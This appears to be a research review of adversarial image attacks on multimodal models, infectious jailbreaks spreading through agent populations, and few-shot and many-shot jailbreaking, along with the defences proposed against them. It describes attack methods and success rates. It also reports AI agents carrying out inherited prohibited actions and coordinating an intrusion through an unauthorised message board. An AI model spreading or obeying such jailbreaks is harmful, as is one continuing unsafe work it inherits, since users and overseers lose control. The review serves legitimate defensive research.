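The 2023 attacks now rarely make commercial models give the description the attacker wants. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, reran them on GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using 100 pairs of source and target pictures and a perturbation budget of 16/255. The Singapore attack succeeded 0% to 4% of the time, even with queries, and the method from the Bard paper succeeded 4% to 7% of the time.

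That test differs from the Bard experiment, which counted any wrong main object as a success. When the attack only had to produce some wrong description, the Bard method still succeeded 45.7% of the time on GPT-4o in *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026). This is about the same as its success rate on GPT-4V in 2023, although the two papers judge success differently.

Newer attacks have more than regained the effectiveness that earlier ones lost. One of them, FOA, comes from *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (2025), which Pang and Du co-wrote with first author Xiaojun Jia ("MLLM" stands for multimodal large language model). FOA matches the embeddings of small patches as well as that of the whole picture, on the reasoning that a single summary of a picture leaves out detail that other encoders may rely on.

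Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy add a way to choose where to change the picture. They cover parts of it, observe how an open model's description changes, and concentrate the attack on the parts that affect the description most. The attack optimises the picture with the Tsinghua group's original momentum method. Without any queries to the commercial models, it succeeded 93% of the time on GPT-5, 81% on Gemini 3.5 Flash and 64% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Letting the target model reason before answering gave little protection, and the attack still succeeded 60% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with extended thinking turned on.

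The largest recent test is in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026), which extended FOA and used 1,000 pairs of pictures per model, again at 16/255. The attack also varies the picture's brightness and colour while optimising it, much as the 2018 random-resizing attack varied the picture's size. The table compares it with MPCAttack, which was on average the strongest earlier attack in the paper's tests. The second model listed for each company is the newer one, tested in August 2026.

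| Target model | MPCAttack | Attack by Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 45.3% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 67.3% | 77.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3% | 81.2% |

The newer OpenAI and Anthropic models were somewhat harder to fool, and the newer Gemini model was slightly easier. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) likewise found the small GPT-5 models more robust than the small GPT-4.1 models when deciding whether a picture and a text match. In every row of the table, though, using the better attack increased attack success more than using the newer model reduced it.

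A low success rate in such a test can also mean only that the surrogates do not resemble the target. In tests by Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, one attack had a 9% success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.6, which would have made the model look safe, but their own attack reached 64%. Some models do seem consistently harder to attack than others. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) reports success rates of around 2% against the small open model Phi-3.5-Vision at every budget, while rates against another small model, Granite-Vision-3.2-2B, exceeded 45% at the larger budgets. Liu and colleagues had also found that an earlier Phi model was the most robust of the three open models they attacked with image classifiers.

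Success rates from different papers are hard to compare. FOA succeeded 84% of the time against Gemini 3.5 Flash in one of the two October 2026 papers and 34% in the other. Against Claude Sonnet 4.6, it succeeded 20% of the time in the first paper and 47.4% in the second. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy accepted a looser match between the descriptions, which could explain the difference on Gemini but not the one on Claude. The papers also used different surrogates and worded the question differently. Sample size also matters. The attack by Jia and colleagues averaged 75.0% over six commercial models with 1,000 pairs, but 85.5% on the 100 pairs they used to tune it.

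Defences remain weaker than the attacks. In the Bard paper, Dong and colleagues argued that adversarial training would be a poor fit for such large models because it takes too much computation, lowers ordinary performance and protects only against the kind of change used in training. They preferred to clean the image before the model receives it, for example with a diffusion model. Later work from their own group weakened the case for cleaning. When Liu and colleagues increased the number of surrogates, the attack's success rose by more than 30% against an image classifier protected by diffusion-based cleaning, and by more than 70% against the denoiser the Tsinghua team had used to win the 2017 competition.

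Jia and colleagues tested their attack on commercial models against six methods of cleaning the image. JPEG compression lowered the attack's success rate from 85.5% to 80.3%, and the most effective method, a learned one called DISCO, lowered it to 58.7%. They did not try an adaptive attack, which would probably succeed more often.

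## How a jailbreak can spread from one agent to a whole population

An attacker who alters an image to fool a vision-language model normally has to deliver it to each target. *Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng et al., 2024), from a team led by Pang at Sea AI Lab, describes a setting in which the models pass the image on themselves. The team simulated populations of agents, meaning language models that each have a role, a memory and a way to exchange messages. They placed one altered image in one agent's memory and let the agents talk. Within 24 rounds of conversation, nearly all the agents in a population of 256 had produced harmful text. The researchers call this an infectious jailbreak. Xiangming Gu and Xiaosen Zheng did the work as interns at the lab, and Du was a co-author.

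### An earlier study of agent teams

The Beijing researchers had studied agents a few months earlier. In *Evil Geniuses*, Tian, Yang and colleagues (2023), including Dong and Su, attacked three software frameworks in which language models play the members of a team. The largest, ChatDev, simulates a software company with seven agents, including a chief executive, a programmer and a code reviewer. The researchers rewrote the team's description so that its members would accept any request, then asked them harmful questions.

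GPT-3.5 alone gave a fully harmful answer 15.3% of the time, compared with 29.2% for a framework with two agents, 31.9% for one with five and 40.3% for ChatDev. Tian and colleagues conclude that risk rises with the number of agents, but this comparison is weak evidence for that. The frameworks also differ in their instructions and structure, and the researchers gave a team ten conversational steps to produce a harmful answer, compared with five for a single agent.

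A second experiment corrupted one role at a time within ChatDev. Corrupting the chief product officer led to fully harmful output in 20.8% of cases, compared with 16.7% for the chief executive, 1.4% for the programmer and zero for the reviewer. ChatDev works in sequence, with senior roles handing instructions to junior ones, so a corrupted role near the start affects every role after it. Tian and colleagues call this a domino effect. They did not model how fast it spreads, and their attacks stayed within one small team.

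### One round of chat

*Agent Smith* has no hierarchy. Every agent runs the same open vision-language model, LLaVA-1.5, with its own persona (a name, a personality, a hobby and so on). Each agent also has a text history of its last three exchanges and an album of ten images. A round of chat goes as follows:

1. The simulation splits the agents at random into questioners and answerers, and pairs each questioner with one answerer.
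2. The questioner reads its persona and history and writes a short plan, which names an image it would like to talk about.
3. A retrieval program compares the plan with every image in the questioner's album, using CLIP embeddings, and picks the closest match.
4. The questioner writes a question about that image and sends both to the answerer.
5. The answerer replies.
6. Both agents store the question and answer in their text histories, but only the answerer stores the image. If a memory is full, its oldest entry drops out.

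The last step lets an image spread, because the answerer now has a copy and can show it to another agent if it becomes a questioner in the next round. Ordinary images spread the same way, but only when they happen to suit an agent's plan. Copies pass only from questioner to answerer.

### What the image has to do

An ideal image for the attacker would meet three conditions for every possible pair of agents:

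- **Retrieval.** If the image is in the questioner's album, the retrieval program picks it whatever the plan contains.
- **A harmful question.** Given the image, the questioner asks the harmful question the attacker chose, whatever is in its history.
- **A harmful answer.** Given the image and that question, the answerer gives the harmful answer the attacker chose, whatever is in its history.

The image spreads when the retrieval condition is met, but it causes harm only when the conditions on the question and answer are also met. It can therefore spread widely while the agents that hold it behave normally.

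Gu and colleagues made their images with the momentum method that the Tsinghua group presented in 2018. They also kept the old limits on the attacker. In some experiments the attacker could change each pixel value by at most 8 or 16 out of 255, and in others the attacker could change only a thin border of the image, but by any amount.

### The epidemic model

Gu and colleagues describe the spread with equations like those for an infectious disease. Call an agent a carrier if the image is in its album, and let $c$ be the share of agents that are carriers. Two probabilities then determine how $c$ changes:

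- $\beta$ is the chance that a carrier who asks a question passes the image to an answerer who lacks it.
- $\gamma$ is the chance that a carrier loses the image in a given round, which counts as recovery.

With $N$ agents there are $N/2$ pairs. In a random pair, the questioner is a carrier and the answerer is not with probability $c(1-c)$, so the pair creates a new carrier with probability $\beta c(1-c)$. Multiplying by the number of pairs and dividing by the number of agents gives the expected rise in $c$ over one round, $\beta c(1-c)/2$. Over the same round, a share $\gamma c$ of the agents recovers:

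$$c_{t+1} = c_t + \frac{\beta c_t(1-c_t)}{2} - \gamma c_t$$

Treating time as continuous turns this into a differential equation with an exact solution:

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \frac{\beta c(1-c)}{2} - \gamma c$$

The share of carriers stops changing when gains equal losses, at $c = 1 - 2\gamma/\beta$. If $\beta > 2\gamma$, the population settles at that level however few carriers there were at the start. If $\beta \le 2\gamma$, losses outweigh gains at every level and the image dies out. The factor of two appears because an agent asks questions in only half of the rounds on average but can lose the image in any round.

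An agent that carries the image shows the harmful behaviour only some of the time, and the model's third probability, $\alpha$, is the chance that it does. The infection ratio, the share of agents that currently show the behaviour, is $\alpha c$. In the paper's example, $\beta = 0.8$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, so carriers level off at 75% of the population. With $\alpha = 0.95$, the infection ratio levels off at about 71%.

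The model also gives the time needed. Starting from one carrier, the number of rounds until carriers make up a chosen share $c_T$ of a large population is

$$T = \frac{2}{\beta - 2\gamma}\left[\ln N + \ln\frac{c_T(\beta-2\gamma)}{\beta-2\gamma-c_T\beta}\right]$$

The number of rounds the jailbreak needs to spread grows only with the logarithm of the population size $N$. In the worst case, $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0$, every carrier always passes the image on and never loses it. Going from a million agents to a billion then multiplies $N$ by 1,000, which adds $2\ln 1000$, or about 14 rounds.

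The continuous version somewhat overestimates how fast the jailbreak spreads. In the worst case, about half of the carriers ask questions in any round and each can create at most one new carrier, so the expected number of carriers grows by a factor of at most 1.5 per round. In the differential equation, the early growth factor is about 1.65. At 1.5 per round, a thousandfold increase takes 17 rounds instead of 14. The growth is still exponential, so the point about population size still holds.

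Gu and colleagues offer $\beta \le 2\gamma$ as a test for any defence, but they leave open how to design one that passes. The test is demanding. If an image always spreads, at least half of its carriers would have to lose it every round. If only 5% of carriers recover each round, a defence would have to cut $\beta$ to 0.1 or less.

### Results with 256 agents

In the main experiments, one agent out of 256 started with the image, and the researchers averaged the results over five harmful target sentences. An agent counted as infected only if it reproduced the target sentence exactly. The researchers tested two sets of instructions for the agents, one that led to brief, similar exchanges and one that encouraged role-play and led to longer, more varied ones. The table gives the results for images altered across the whole picture.

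| Pixel budget | Conversations | Ever infected by round 8 | Ever infected by round 16 | Ever infected by round 24 | Currently infected at round 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | Brief | 23.1% | 93.8% | 99.6% | 90.4% |
| 8/255 | Varied | 17.1% | 89.3% | 99.5% | 82.2% |
| 16/255 | Brief | 23.1% | 93.8% | 99.6% | 90.6% |
| 16/255 | Varied | 17.7% | 88.2% | 99.5% | 82.4% |

Changing only the border gave similar figures, with 89% to 94% of agents infected at least once by round 16. In brief conversations, the share ever infected was the same at both pixel budgets, which suggests the image was already spreading as fast as random pairing allowed. The figures also fit the model. With 256 agents, one initial carrier, $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0$, its round-by-round equation predicts that 83% carry the image at round 16.

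The researchers tried two simpler attacks, an image with written instructions in it and a text prompt placed in one agent's chat history, but neither infected any agents. An attacker who jailbroke one new agent by hand in each round would reach 32 of the 256 agents after 32 rounds.

A smaller image album should help agents recover, because new images push the harmful one out sooner. With room for two images, 44% to 56% of agents were infected at round 16, compared with 78% to 90% with room for ten. The current infection ratio reached 90% at about round 23 or 24 with the smaller album, and at round 17 or 18 with the larger one. Lengthening the text history from three exchanges to fifteen made little difference.

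The two-image result also exposes a weakness in the model. An agent receives a new image about every second round, so both images in its album should be replaced in about four rounds. That makes $\gamma$ roughly 0.25, and the model then predicts that carriers level off at 50%, but the actual infection went past 90%. The likely reason is that $\gamma$ falls as the infection grows, because more of the incoming images are copies of the harmful one and don't help an agent recover.

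The attack sometimes failed in varied conversations when the pixel budget was below 8/255 or the border was narrower than six pixels. In three failed runs that the researchers examined, the infection ratio rose very slowly, dropped suddenly or stayed low throughout. The image still spread quickly in all three, with $\beta$ high, but $\alpha$ fell because carriers stopped producing the exact target sentence.

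Part of this failure comes from the scoring, which counted only exact matches. Agents in the failed runs often wrote the harmful sentence with a few words changed or something irrelevant added, such as a question about the colour of the sky. When Gu and colleagues also counted close matches, the infection ratios were higher.

When half of the agents ran LLaVA-1.5 and half ran InstructBLIP, another open model, the attack still infected almost all agents of both kinds by the end. The researchers had built the image using both models, so this experiment does not show that the image would spread to agents running a model that wasn't used to build it.

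Resizing, flipping or compressing images as agents exchanged them didn't stop the infection from spreading, but it made the infection ratio fluctuate once it was near 90%. For this test, the researchers had prepared the adversarial image to withstand these specific changes and allowed larger perturbations, up to 32/255.

The researchers also replaced the harmful sentence with a command written as a function call. Almost all agents produced the command before round 24. The function was a placeholder that printed a message, but an agent connected to real tools could have carried out a real action.

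### The million-agent run

The paper's title refers to a single image and one million agents, and its opening figure describes placing that image in the memory of one randomly chosen agent. For the million-agent run, however, Gu and colleagues report placing copies in 1,024 agents' albums to save computing time. Even so, 32 rounds of chat among a million agents take nearly a month on eight high-end graphics processors.

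At round 22, 96.2% of the agents were infected. The round-by-round equation, again with $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0$, gives 96.3% for the same starting point, so the simulation nearly matched the worst case. Two smaller runs, with about 16,000 and 131,000 agents, also began with one carrier in every 1,024 and gave similar results. The model predicts this because the share of carriers depends on the starting share, not on population size.

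Starting from one agent in a million would take about 17 more rounds, the time carriers need to multiply from one to about a thousand. Chance would also matter more, because the equations describe averages over many carriers, while a lone carrier can lose the image before passing it on. The runs that started from a single agent, with populations of 256 and 1,024, suggest that this risk was small in the simulation. The claim about a million agents is therefore a reasonable extrapolation from the model, but the experiment did not test it directly.

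### How realistic the simulation is

Gu and colleagues present random pairing as a proof of concept, and several features of their simulation favour the attacker. Any agent can meet any other, so the image is never confined to one part of the population. Every conversation involves an image, and the answering agent always saves it without checking. In most experiments all agents share one model and one retrieval program, so an image that works on one agent works on nearly all of them.

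The attacker also has white-box access to that model and to the retrieval encoder, and can write to one agent's memory. Such access is plausible for someone who joins an open network of agents running a public model. It is much less plausible for commercial models, and jailbreak images built on an open model usually fail against those.

LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023. It had some safety alignment, since the smaller version complied with only 28 of 574 harmful strings when the researchers entered them directly. But the results are weak evidence of how well an image would spread among the much stronger models of 2026, and the later tests of spread among current models use text rather than images.

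### Curing agents with a second image

*Cowpox* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the first defence built for this attack, spreads a competing image. It gave the defender control of only 4 of the 128 agents. These agents chat like the others, but a language model inspects their answers for harmful content. When it finds some, the agent makes a "cure", a harmless image that the retrieval program ranks above the harmful one. Agents that receive the cure show it to others, so it spreads by the same route as the attack.

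The inspector was right only 89% of the time, even with three attempts at each answer. That may be enough, because a spreading image reaches the defending agents repeatedly and they only need to catch it once.

At round 50, 94% to 99% of agents were infected without the defence, compared with 0% to 3% with it. Even with the defence, the share of agents infected at any one time first rose to a peak of 55% to 78%, and by round 32 between 84% and 92% of agents had been infected at least once. With 16 defending agents instead of 4, the peak fell to about 40%.

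Cowpox does not satisfy the $\beta \le 2\gamma$ rule at first, because the infection grows as if there were no defence until a defending agent meets the harmful image. Once the cure is circulating, it lowers $\beta$ by stopping carriers from retrieving the harmful image, and it helps infected agents recover. Wu, Zhang and colleagues restate the original rule but prove a different condition. In their analysis, the infection eventually disappears if the cure converts infected agents faster than the harmful image converts cured ones. The proof gives no upper bound on how many agents become infected before then.

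The researchers also tested an adaptive attack. At round 65, the attacker altered the cure further so that it would outrank the original cure. The second outbreak peaked much lower than the first. They attribute this to the attacker having a harder task than the defender, since the attacker's image must rank highly and also cause harmful output, while the cure only has to rank highly. The argument about ranking is sensible, but an attacker could also try to get harmful answers past the inspector, which is the weaker part of the system.

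The researchers acknowledge that a successful cure makes the agents' conversations monotonous, because the agents keep choosing the same one or two cure images.

### Letting each agent clean its own album

Ma, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads*, object to cures mainly because an agent that always retrieves the cure stops behaving harmfully but doesn't return to normal. They propose instead that every agent check itself before it communicates.

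The agent privately simulates several conversations, playing a different pair of characters in each. In a healthy agent, different characters choose different images and say different things, whereas in an infected one they keep retrieving the same image and producing similar text. If both the images and the text show too little variety, the agent treats itself as infected. If its behaviour has just changed sharply, it deletes the newest image. Otherwise it splits the album in half, tests each half and keeps dividing the suspicious part until only a few images remain, which it deletes.

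In simulations with 128 agents, 4 of them infected at the start, at most seven agents (5.5%) ever showed the harmful behaviour. In the same tests, Cowpox often let nearly all agents become infected at least once.

This defence easily meets the condition $\beta \le 2\gamma$. Ma and colleagues use the same round-by-round equation and threshold as *Agent Smith*. Their check caught 92% to 96% of infections from attacks using borders six and eight pixels wide. If every agent runs the check each round, $\gamma$ is above 0.9, and 0.5 would be enough even against an image that always spreads. Agents also clean their albums before talking, so carriers have fewer chances to pass the image on.

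This check takes more computation than Cowpox because every agent has to run it, and each run involves several simulated conversations. It also wrongly flagged about 7% of healthy agents in those border attacks. The test conditions probably made detection easier, because the attack is designed to produce one fixed sentence, which makes infected agents unusually alike. An image that led to harmful but varied replies would be harder to detect, since the check requires both signs of infection.

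### Spread through text and shared files

A jailbreak can also spread through text alone. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (2025) summarises two early examples. Lee and Tiwari used a prompt that copied itself from agent to agent and led systems running GPT-4o to take harmful actions more than 80% of the time. Cohen and colleagues spread a similar prompt between simulated email assistants. They also built a filter that compares each new email with the earlier ones in the chain to stop such copying, which lowers $\beta$ in the epidemic model.

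Text attacks matter most in systems where outsiders can reach only a few agents. *Mind Viruses* (2026), a study of simulated teams of coding agents, points out that an attacker can influence the other agents in such a system only through an idea that agents pass on. Those agents may also have more responsibility and wider permissions.

Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, a paper from Tencent, give a more general form of the threshold. They use the reproduction number from epidemiology, the average number of new infections that one infected agent causes at the start of an outbreak:

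$$R_0 = \frac{\text{contact rate} \times \text{chance of adoption}}{\text{recovery rate}}$$

In *Agent Smith*, an agent asks questions in half of the rounds, so the contact rate is 1/2 and $R_0 = \beta/2\gamma$. An outbreak dies out if $R_0$ is at most 1, which is the same rule as before. The general form also covers systems in which agents contact several others at once or hardly any.

Wu, Ying and colleagues tested whether an agent would continue another agent's unsafe work, using four model set-ups in 20 scenarios they built. On normal tasks, the agents took a prohibited action in 0% to 5% of scenarios. When they inherited a half-finished task already heading towards that action, they carried it out in 40% to 95% of scenarios. Direct requests for the same action succeeded 5 to 45 percentage points less often.

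These figures show that agents that rarely start something harmful may readily continue it. The figures don't give a value for $R_0$, because the experiment did not test whether the second agent would pass the behaviour to a third. The unsafe work also came from a model with deliberately weakened refusals, not from a spontaneous failure.

The study was prompted partly by a 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents exchanged information on an unauthorised message board during an intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face. An outside investigation by METR and Redwood, two AI safety organisations, counted roughly 1,200 participants on the board and about 700 agents that took part in the attack. Wu, Ying and colleagues say the incident doesn't establish an epidemic, because the agents may have found the board independently or through something in their shared instructions.

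*AgentWorm* (2026) models a network in which each infected agent contacts five others per cycle. Attempts to infect Kimi-K2.5, the most resistant model in the study, succeeded 40% of the time. At that rate, *AgentWorm* predicts that about 95% of the population will end up infected even if people or monitoring software clean up 5% of infected agents per cycle. Each infected agent produces two new infections per cycle, which triples the total, so two thirds of infected agents would have to recover per cycle to stop the growth. Occasional clean-up therefore does little unless agents also contact fewer others or attempts succeed less often.

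The agents in *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) are closer to products that people use. Each belongs to a different person, has a private memory and cannot message the others. They are connected only through documents that their users exchange and ask them to read and write. The assistants ran GPT-5.6 Luna, a far more recent model than LLaVA-1.5. In the larger simulations, an attack that started from one document reached 60% to 80% of them, through chains of up to eight steps. This suggests that $R_0$ was above 1 early on, even though contact was limited and the assistants did not mix at random.

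The main version of the attack worked only if the assistants could connect to an outside service the attacker controlled. When assistants had to reproduce the attack from memory alone, their summaries and paraphrases degraded it at every step. Restricting outside connections would therefore block the more effective version.

One defence against malicious text prompts gives agents false memories of having behaved well. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes an experiment by Peigné and colleagues in a simulated chemical research facility with seven agents. A malicious prompt passed from one agent to another could lead to an explosion. With no defence, the facility avoided an explosion in 76.7% of runs. Adding a memory of refusing a malicious prompt raised this to 83.3%, and a memory of also warning colleagues raised it to 90.0%. The agents remained as willing as before to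 accept unusual but harmless requests.

These "vaccines" mainly lower the chance of adoption. Ten per cent of runs still ended in an explosion. The summary gives only the final outcomes, so we can't tell whether the vaccines brought $R_0$ below 1.

*INFA-Guard* (2026) uses the structure of the network instead. It distinguishes infected agents from the original attackers and searches for them along the paths an attacker's messages could have taken. Finding and treating them raises the recovery rate. The method should work best where agents have a few fixed contacts. With random pairing, as in *Agent Smith*, nearly every agent soon has some path back to the attacker, so these paths are much less useful for finding the infected ones.

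Operators can also reduce contact between agents directly, but they first have to know where it exists. Wu, Ying and colleagues examined public systems for testing coding agents, in which separate runs are meant to be independent. In one, two agents' workspaces ran in separate containers but shared a default network, so the researchers could pass information from one to the other. Turning off the receiving container's network connection blocked the transfer, but programs inside it still ran normally.

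## Jailbreaking a text model with a few example dialogues

The image attacks described so far cannot work on a text-only model, because it has no pixel values to adjust. In *Improved Few-Shot Jailbreaking Can Circumvent Aligned Language Models and Their Defenses*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) searched over whole example dialogues instead. In each dialogue, an assistant complies with a harmful request. The attacker places several of these dialogues before the real request, and the model tends to continue the pattern. Earlier work had used as many as hundreds of examples. The team at Sea AI Lab, which again included Pang and Du, asked whether a handful would be enough.

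### Why examples can undo safety training

Language models can learn a task from examples in their input, with no change to their weights. A model shown a few English words with their French translations will usually translate the next word. Researchers call this in-context learning.

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) used example dialogues against safety training in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*. Five harmful examples had almost no effect on GPT-4, but ten raised the attack success rate to 46% and twenty to 81%. First author Zeming Wei, of Peking University, later worked with the Tsinghua group.

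Wei and colleagues explain the effect by treating a model as a mixture of two sources of text, one harmful and one safe, where the harmful source has a small weight $\lambda$. Each harmful example is evidence that the conversation comes from the harmful source. The attack gets within $\epsilon$ of that source's level of harm once the number of examples $k$ satisfies

$$k \ge \frac{1}{\Delta}\left(\ln 2 + \ln\frac{1}{\lambda} + \ln\frac{1}{\epsilon}\right)$$

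Here $\Delta$ measures how clearly a single example distinguishes the two sources. With $\lambda = 0.001$, $\Delta = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, eleven examples are enough. Safety training that made $\lambda$ a thousand times smaller would raise the number only to eighteen.

Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, took the number of examples much further. This team, led from the AI company Anthropic, tried up to 256 examples on Claude 2.0. Five had no effect on requests for violent or deceptive content, but 256 worked consistently. The improvement followed a power law:

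$$-\mathbb{E}[\log P(\text{harmful answer})] = C n^{-\alpha} + K$$

The left side falls as the harmful answer becomes more likely. On the right, $n$ is the number of examples and $\alpha$ sets how quickly they take effect. Further safety training raised $C$ but left $\alpha$ almost unchanged, even when the training data included this attack. If $\alpha$ were 0.5 and $K$ zero, doubling $C$ would mean the attacker needed four times as many examples, which would delay the attack but not stop it. Larger models needed fewer examples, probably because they are better at in-context learning.

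Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a summary for general readers, says the company briefed other developers before publishing. It links the problem to the growth of context windows, the amount of text a model can take in at once, from about 4,000 tokens in early 2023 to a million or more in some models. Most open models still had much shorter windows, so hundreds of examples would not fit. Zheng and colleagues set out to jailbreak these models with only a few examples.

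### Searching over dialogues

Their search tries different combinations of ready-made examples and keeps those that raise the target model's probability of starting a compliant answer. This requires access to the model's output probabilities, whereas a pure black-box attack uses only the model's answers, but it doesn't require gradients.

Optimising text token by token is difficult and often produces gibberish. Searching over whole dialogues avoids much of this difficulty because every candidate already consists mostly of normal sentences.

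The search also needed few queries, averaging 88 per successful jailbreak of Llama-2. In the same comparison, the gradient attack on text, which takes about 250,000 queries, succeeded only 54% of the time. PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, needed about 34 queries but succeeded only 10% of the time.

The attack also depended on knowing the target's chat format, which is public for open models. When the researchers used the wrong format on Llama-2, its success rate dropped to 6% or less, even with the search. They acknowledge that developers could weaken the attack by hiding or randomising the format.

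### How the researchers tested it

The five main targets were open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, OpenChat-3.5, Starling-LM-7B and Qwen1.5-7B-Chat. The main test used 50 requests from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. The search used three random restarts, compared with 10 to 100 in earlier attacks.

Zheng and colleagues took care to use the correct system prompt, the text that an operator places before every conversation. Llama-2's default system prompt contains safety instructions, so leaving it out means testing a less protected model than the one its developer intended people to use. AutoDAN, an attack that improves prompts with a genetic algorithm, succeeded 60.8% of the time without the system prompt and 2.0% with it. The few-example attack reached 96% in both cases. System prompts still matter for recent models. Anthropic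 reports that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions used on Anthropic's chat site than with no system prompt.

The researchers scored each answer in two ways. One check looked for stock refusal phrases and counted an answer without any as a successful jailbreak. The other used a language model trained to recognise unsafe content. The two checks usually agreed. In one test with two example dialogues and a defence that scrambles the input, however, the phrase check gave a success rate of 90% and the language model gave 4%. The scrambling probably produced answers that neither refused nor contained anything harmful.

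They also checked whether the attack was simply copying its examples, which came from the same collection as the test requests. Removing examples similar to the target request hardly changed the results. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, the attack still succeeded about 90% of the time.

### Results against defended models

Llama-2 was the main model used to test added defences. The table gives attack success rates, as scored by the judge model, for attacks using examples chosen by the search.

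| Added defence | How it works | 2 examples | 4 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Llama-2's own safety training only | 58% | 96% | 96% |
| Self-Reminder | Adds instructions to answer responsibly | 74% | 96% | 94% |
| In-context defence | Adds two example refusals before the conversation | 20% | 94% | 94% |
| Perplexity filter | Rejects inputs with very improbable wording | 58% | 96% | 96% |
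| Retokenization | Splits words into smaller pieces than usual | 64% | 94% | 96% |
| SmoothLLM (patch version) | Randomly alters several copies of the input and combines the results | 2% | 66% | 86% |
| SafeDecoding | Mixes in the output probabilities of a safety-focused model | 74% | 96% | 94% |
| Llama Guard | Uses a second model to screen the answer | 82% | 98% | 96% |

With eight examples, no defence brought the success rate below 86%. On Llama-3, the attack needed more examples but still succeeded more than 90% of the time. Zheng and colleagues summarise the success rates on these two models, with and without defences, as above 80% and mostly above 95%. With only 50 requests, a measured rate of 96% is compatible with a true rate from about 87% to 99%.

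The search accounts for much of this success. Eight randomly chosen examples succeeded 38% of the time against Llama-2 without added defences. That rate rose to 70% under the retokenization defence and 84% under SafeDecoding, so adding a defence to a safety-trained model can weaken it against an attack the defence was not built for.

It is less certain how much the attack reduced the number of examples needed. When Zheng and colleagues rebuilt the older attack with their own examples, it never worked on Llama-2 with 32 examples but worked 92% of the time with 64. Wei and colleagues had reported a 58% success rate with ten. The choice of examples evidently matters a lot, which is also why a search helps.

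The researchers also attacked a November 2023 version of GPT-4 and succeeded 84% to 86% of the time with one or two examples. For this test, they placed the examples inside a long set of instructions. A single random example presented this way succeeded 40% of the time, while Wei and colleagues had no success with one example on an earlier GPT-4. The instructions therefore probably account for much of the success, and the result is weaker evidence of the examples' own effect.

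### What the attack kept from image research

The test design closely follows that of the earlier image work. The researchers attacked both defended and undefended models, and adapted the attack to SmoothLLM and Llama Guard, the defences that required it. They also released their code as a baseline for others to reuse, much as the momentum attack had become a baseline for images.

Zheng and colleagues, however, set no perturbation budget. They add long passages of new text without measuring how far the resulting prompt is from the original request. The context window is the only firm limit on how much they can add.

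Readability in text attacks partly plays the role that invisibility plays in image attacks. An earlier attack that appended optimised gibberish also succeeded about 90% of the time against Llama-2, but a perplexity filter stopped it completely. The example dialogues passed the same filter because they are mostly normal language. The filter's threshold limits the attacker somewhat as the perturbation budget does in image attacks, but the defender chooses the threshold and can change it, while the budget is a rule of the experiment that applies to every attack.

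Transfer also mattered less. The researchers reused one collection of examples for all the models, but the search ran on each target separately.

### How defenders responded

Wei and colleagues considered adversarial training impractical for language models and proposed an in-context defence, which adds one or two example refusals to the start of the conversation. It worked well against gibberish suffixes built on other models, cutting their success rate on the open model Vicuna from 60% to 4%. It was much weaker against ten harmful examples, whose success rate fell only from 87% to 56%. Anil and colleagues also found it weak against 205 examples on Claude 2.0, where it lowered the success rate from 61% to 54%. Placing warning texts before and after the input lowered the rate to 2%, but Anil's team had not yet measured how the warnings affected ordinary use.

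*Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (2025) describes a later variant that tries to choose better refusals. It stores safe examples and adds to the model's context the few that best match the incoming request.

In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025), Ackerman and Nina Panickssery, a co-author of the original many-shot paper, tried training again as a defense. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 conversations, some of which were many-shot attacks that ended in a proper response. They also tested removing the chat-format markers from user input, so that an attacker has to invent substitutes. Together, the two measures nearly removed the attacker's benefit from adding examples, and the trained model refused fewer harmless requests than before.

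This contradicts the earlier finding that training only delays the attack. The length of the training attacks may explain the difference. Anil and colleagues trained on attacks with up to ten examples and tested with up to thirty, while Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 65 and tested with up to 48. Their model may therefore have learned to resist only the lengths it had seen. They estimate that on one dataset the attack would start working again at about 256 examples, which would need four times the model's context window.

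Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) returned to example refusals in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*. Their defence, SafeEnd, adds a single fixed refusal after the user's request, a placement Wei and colleagues had mentioned as a possibility in 2023. On Llama-3.1-8B, many-shot attacks succeeded 63.5% of the time with no defence, 58.0% with the refusal at the start, 42.5% in the middle and 4.2% at the end. The defence remained effective against attacks with as many as 256 harmful examples.

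That result is hard to reconcile with the mixture model, which gives no reason for an example's position to matter. Chen and colleagues measured the model's internal activations and found that each harmful example moved the representation of the same request further from the region associated with refusals. They instead compare this shift to a small step of harmful fine-tuning, which a refusal just before the answer can reverse. The comparison relies on approximate mathematics, and the position test supports it only indirectly.

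SafeEnd only slightly increased refusals of harmless requests. On two tests of over-refusal, Llama-3.1-8B refused 9.2% and 8.4% of these requests with SafeEnd, compared with 9.0% and 8.0% without it. A training-based defence raised the rates to 28.0% and 17.0%.

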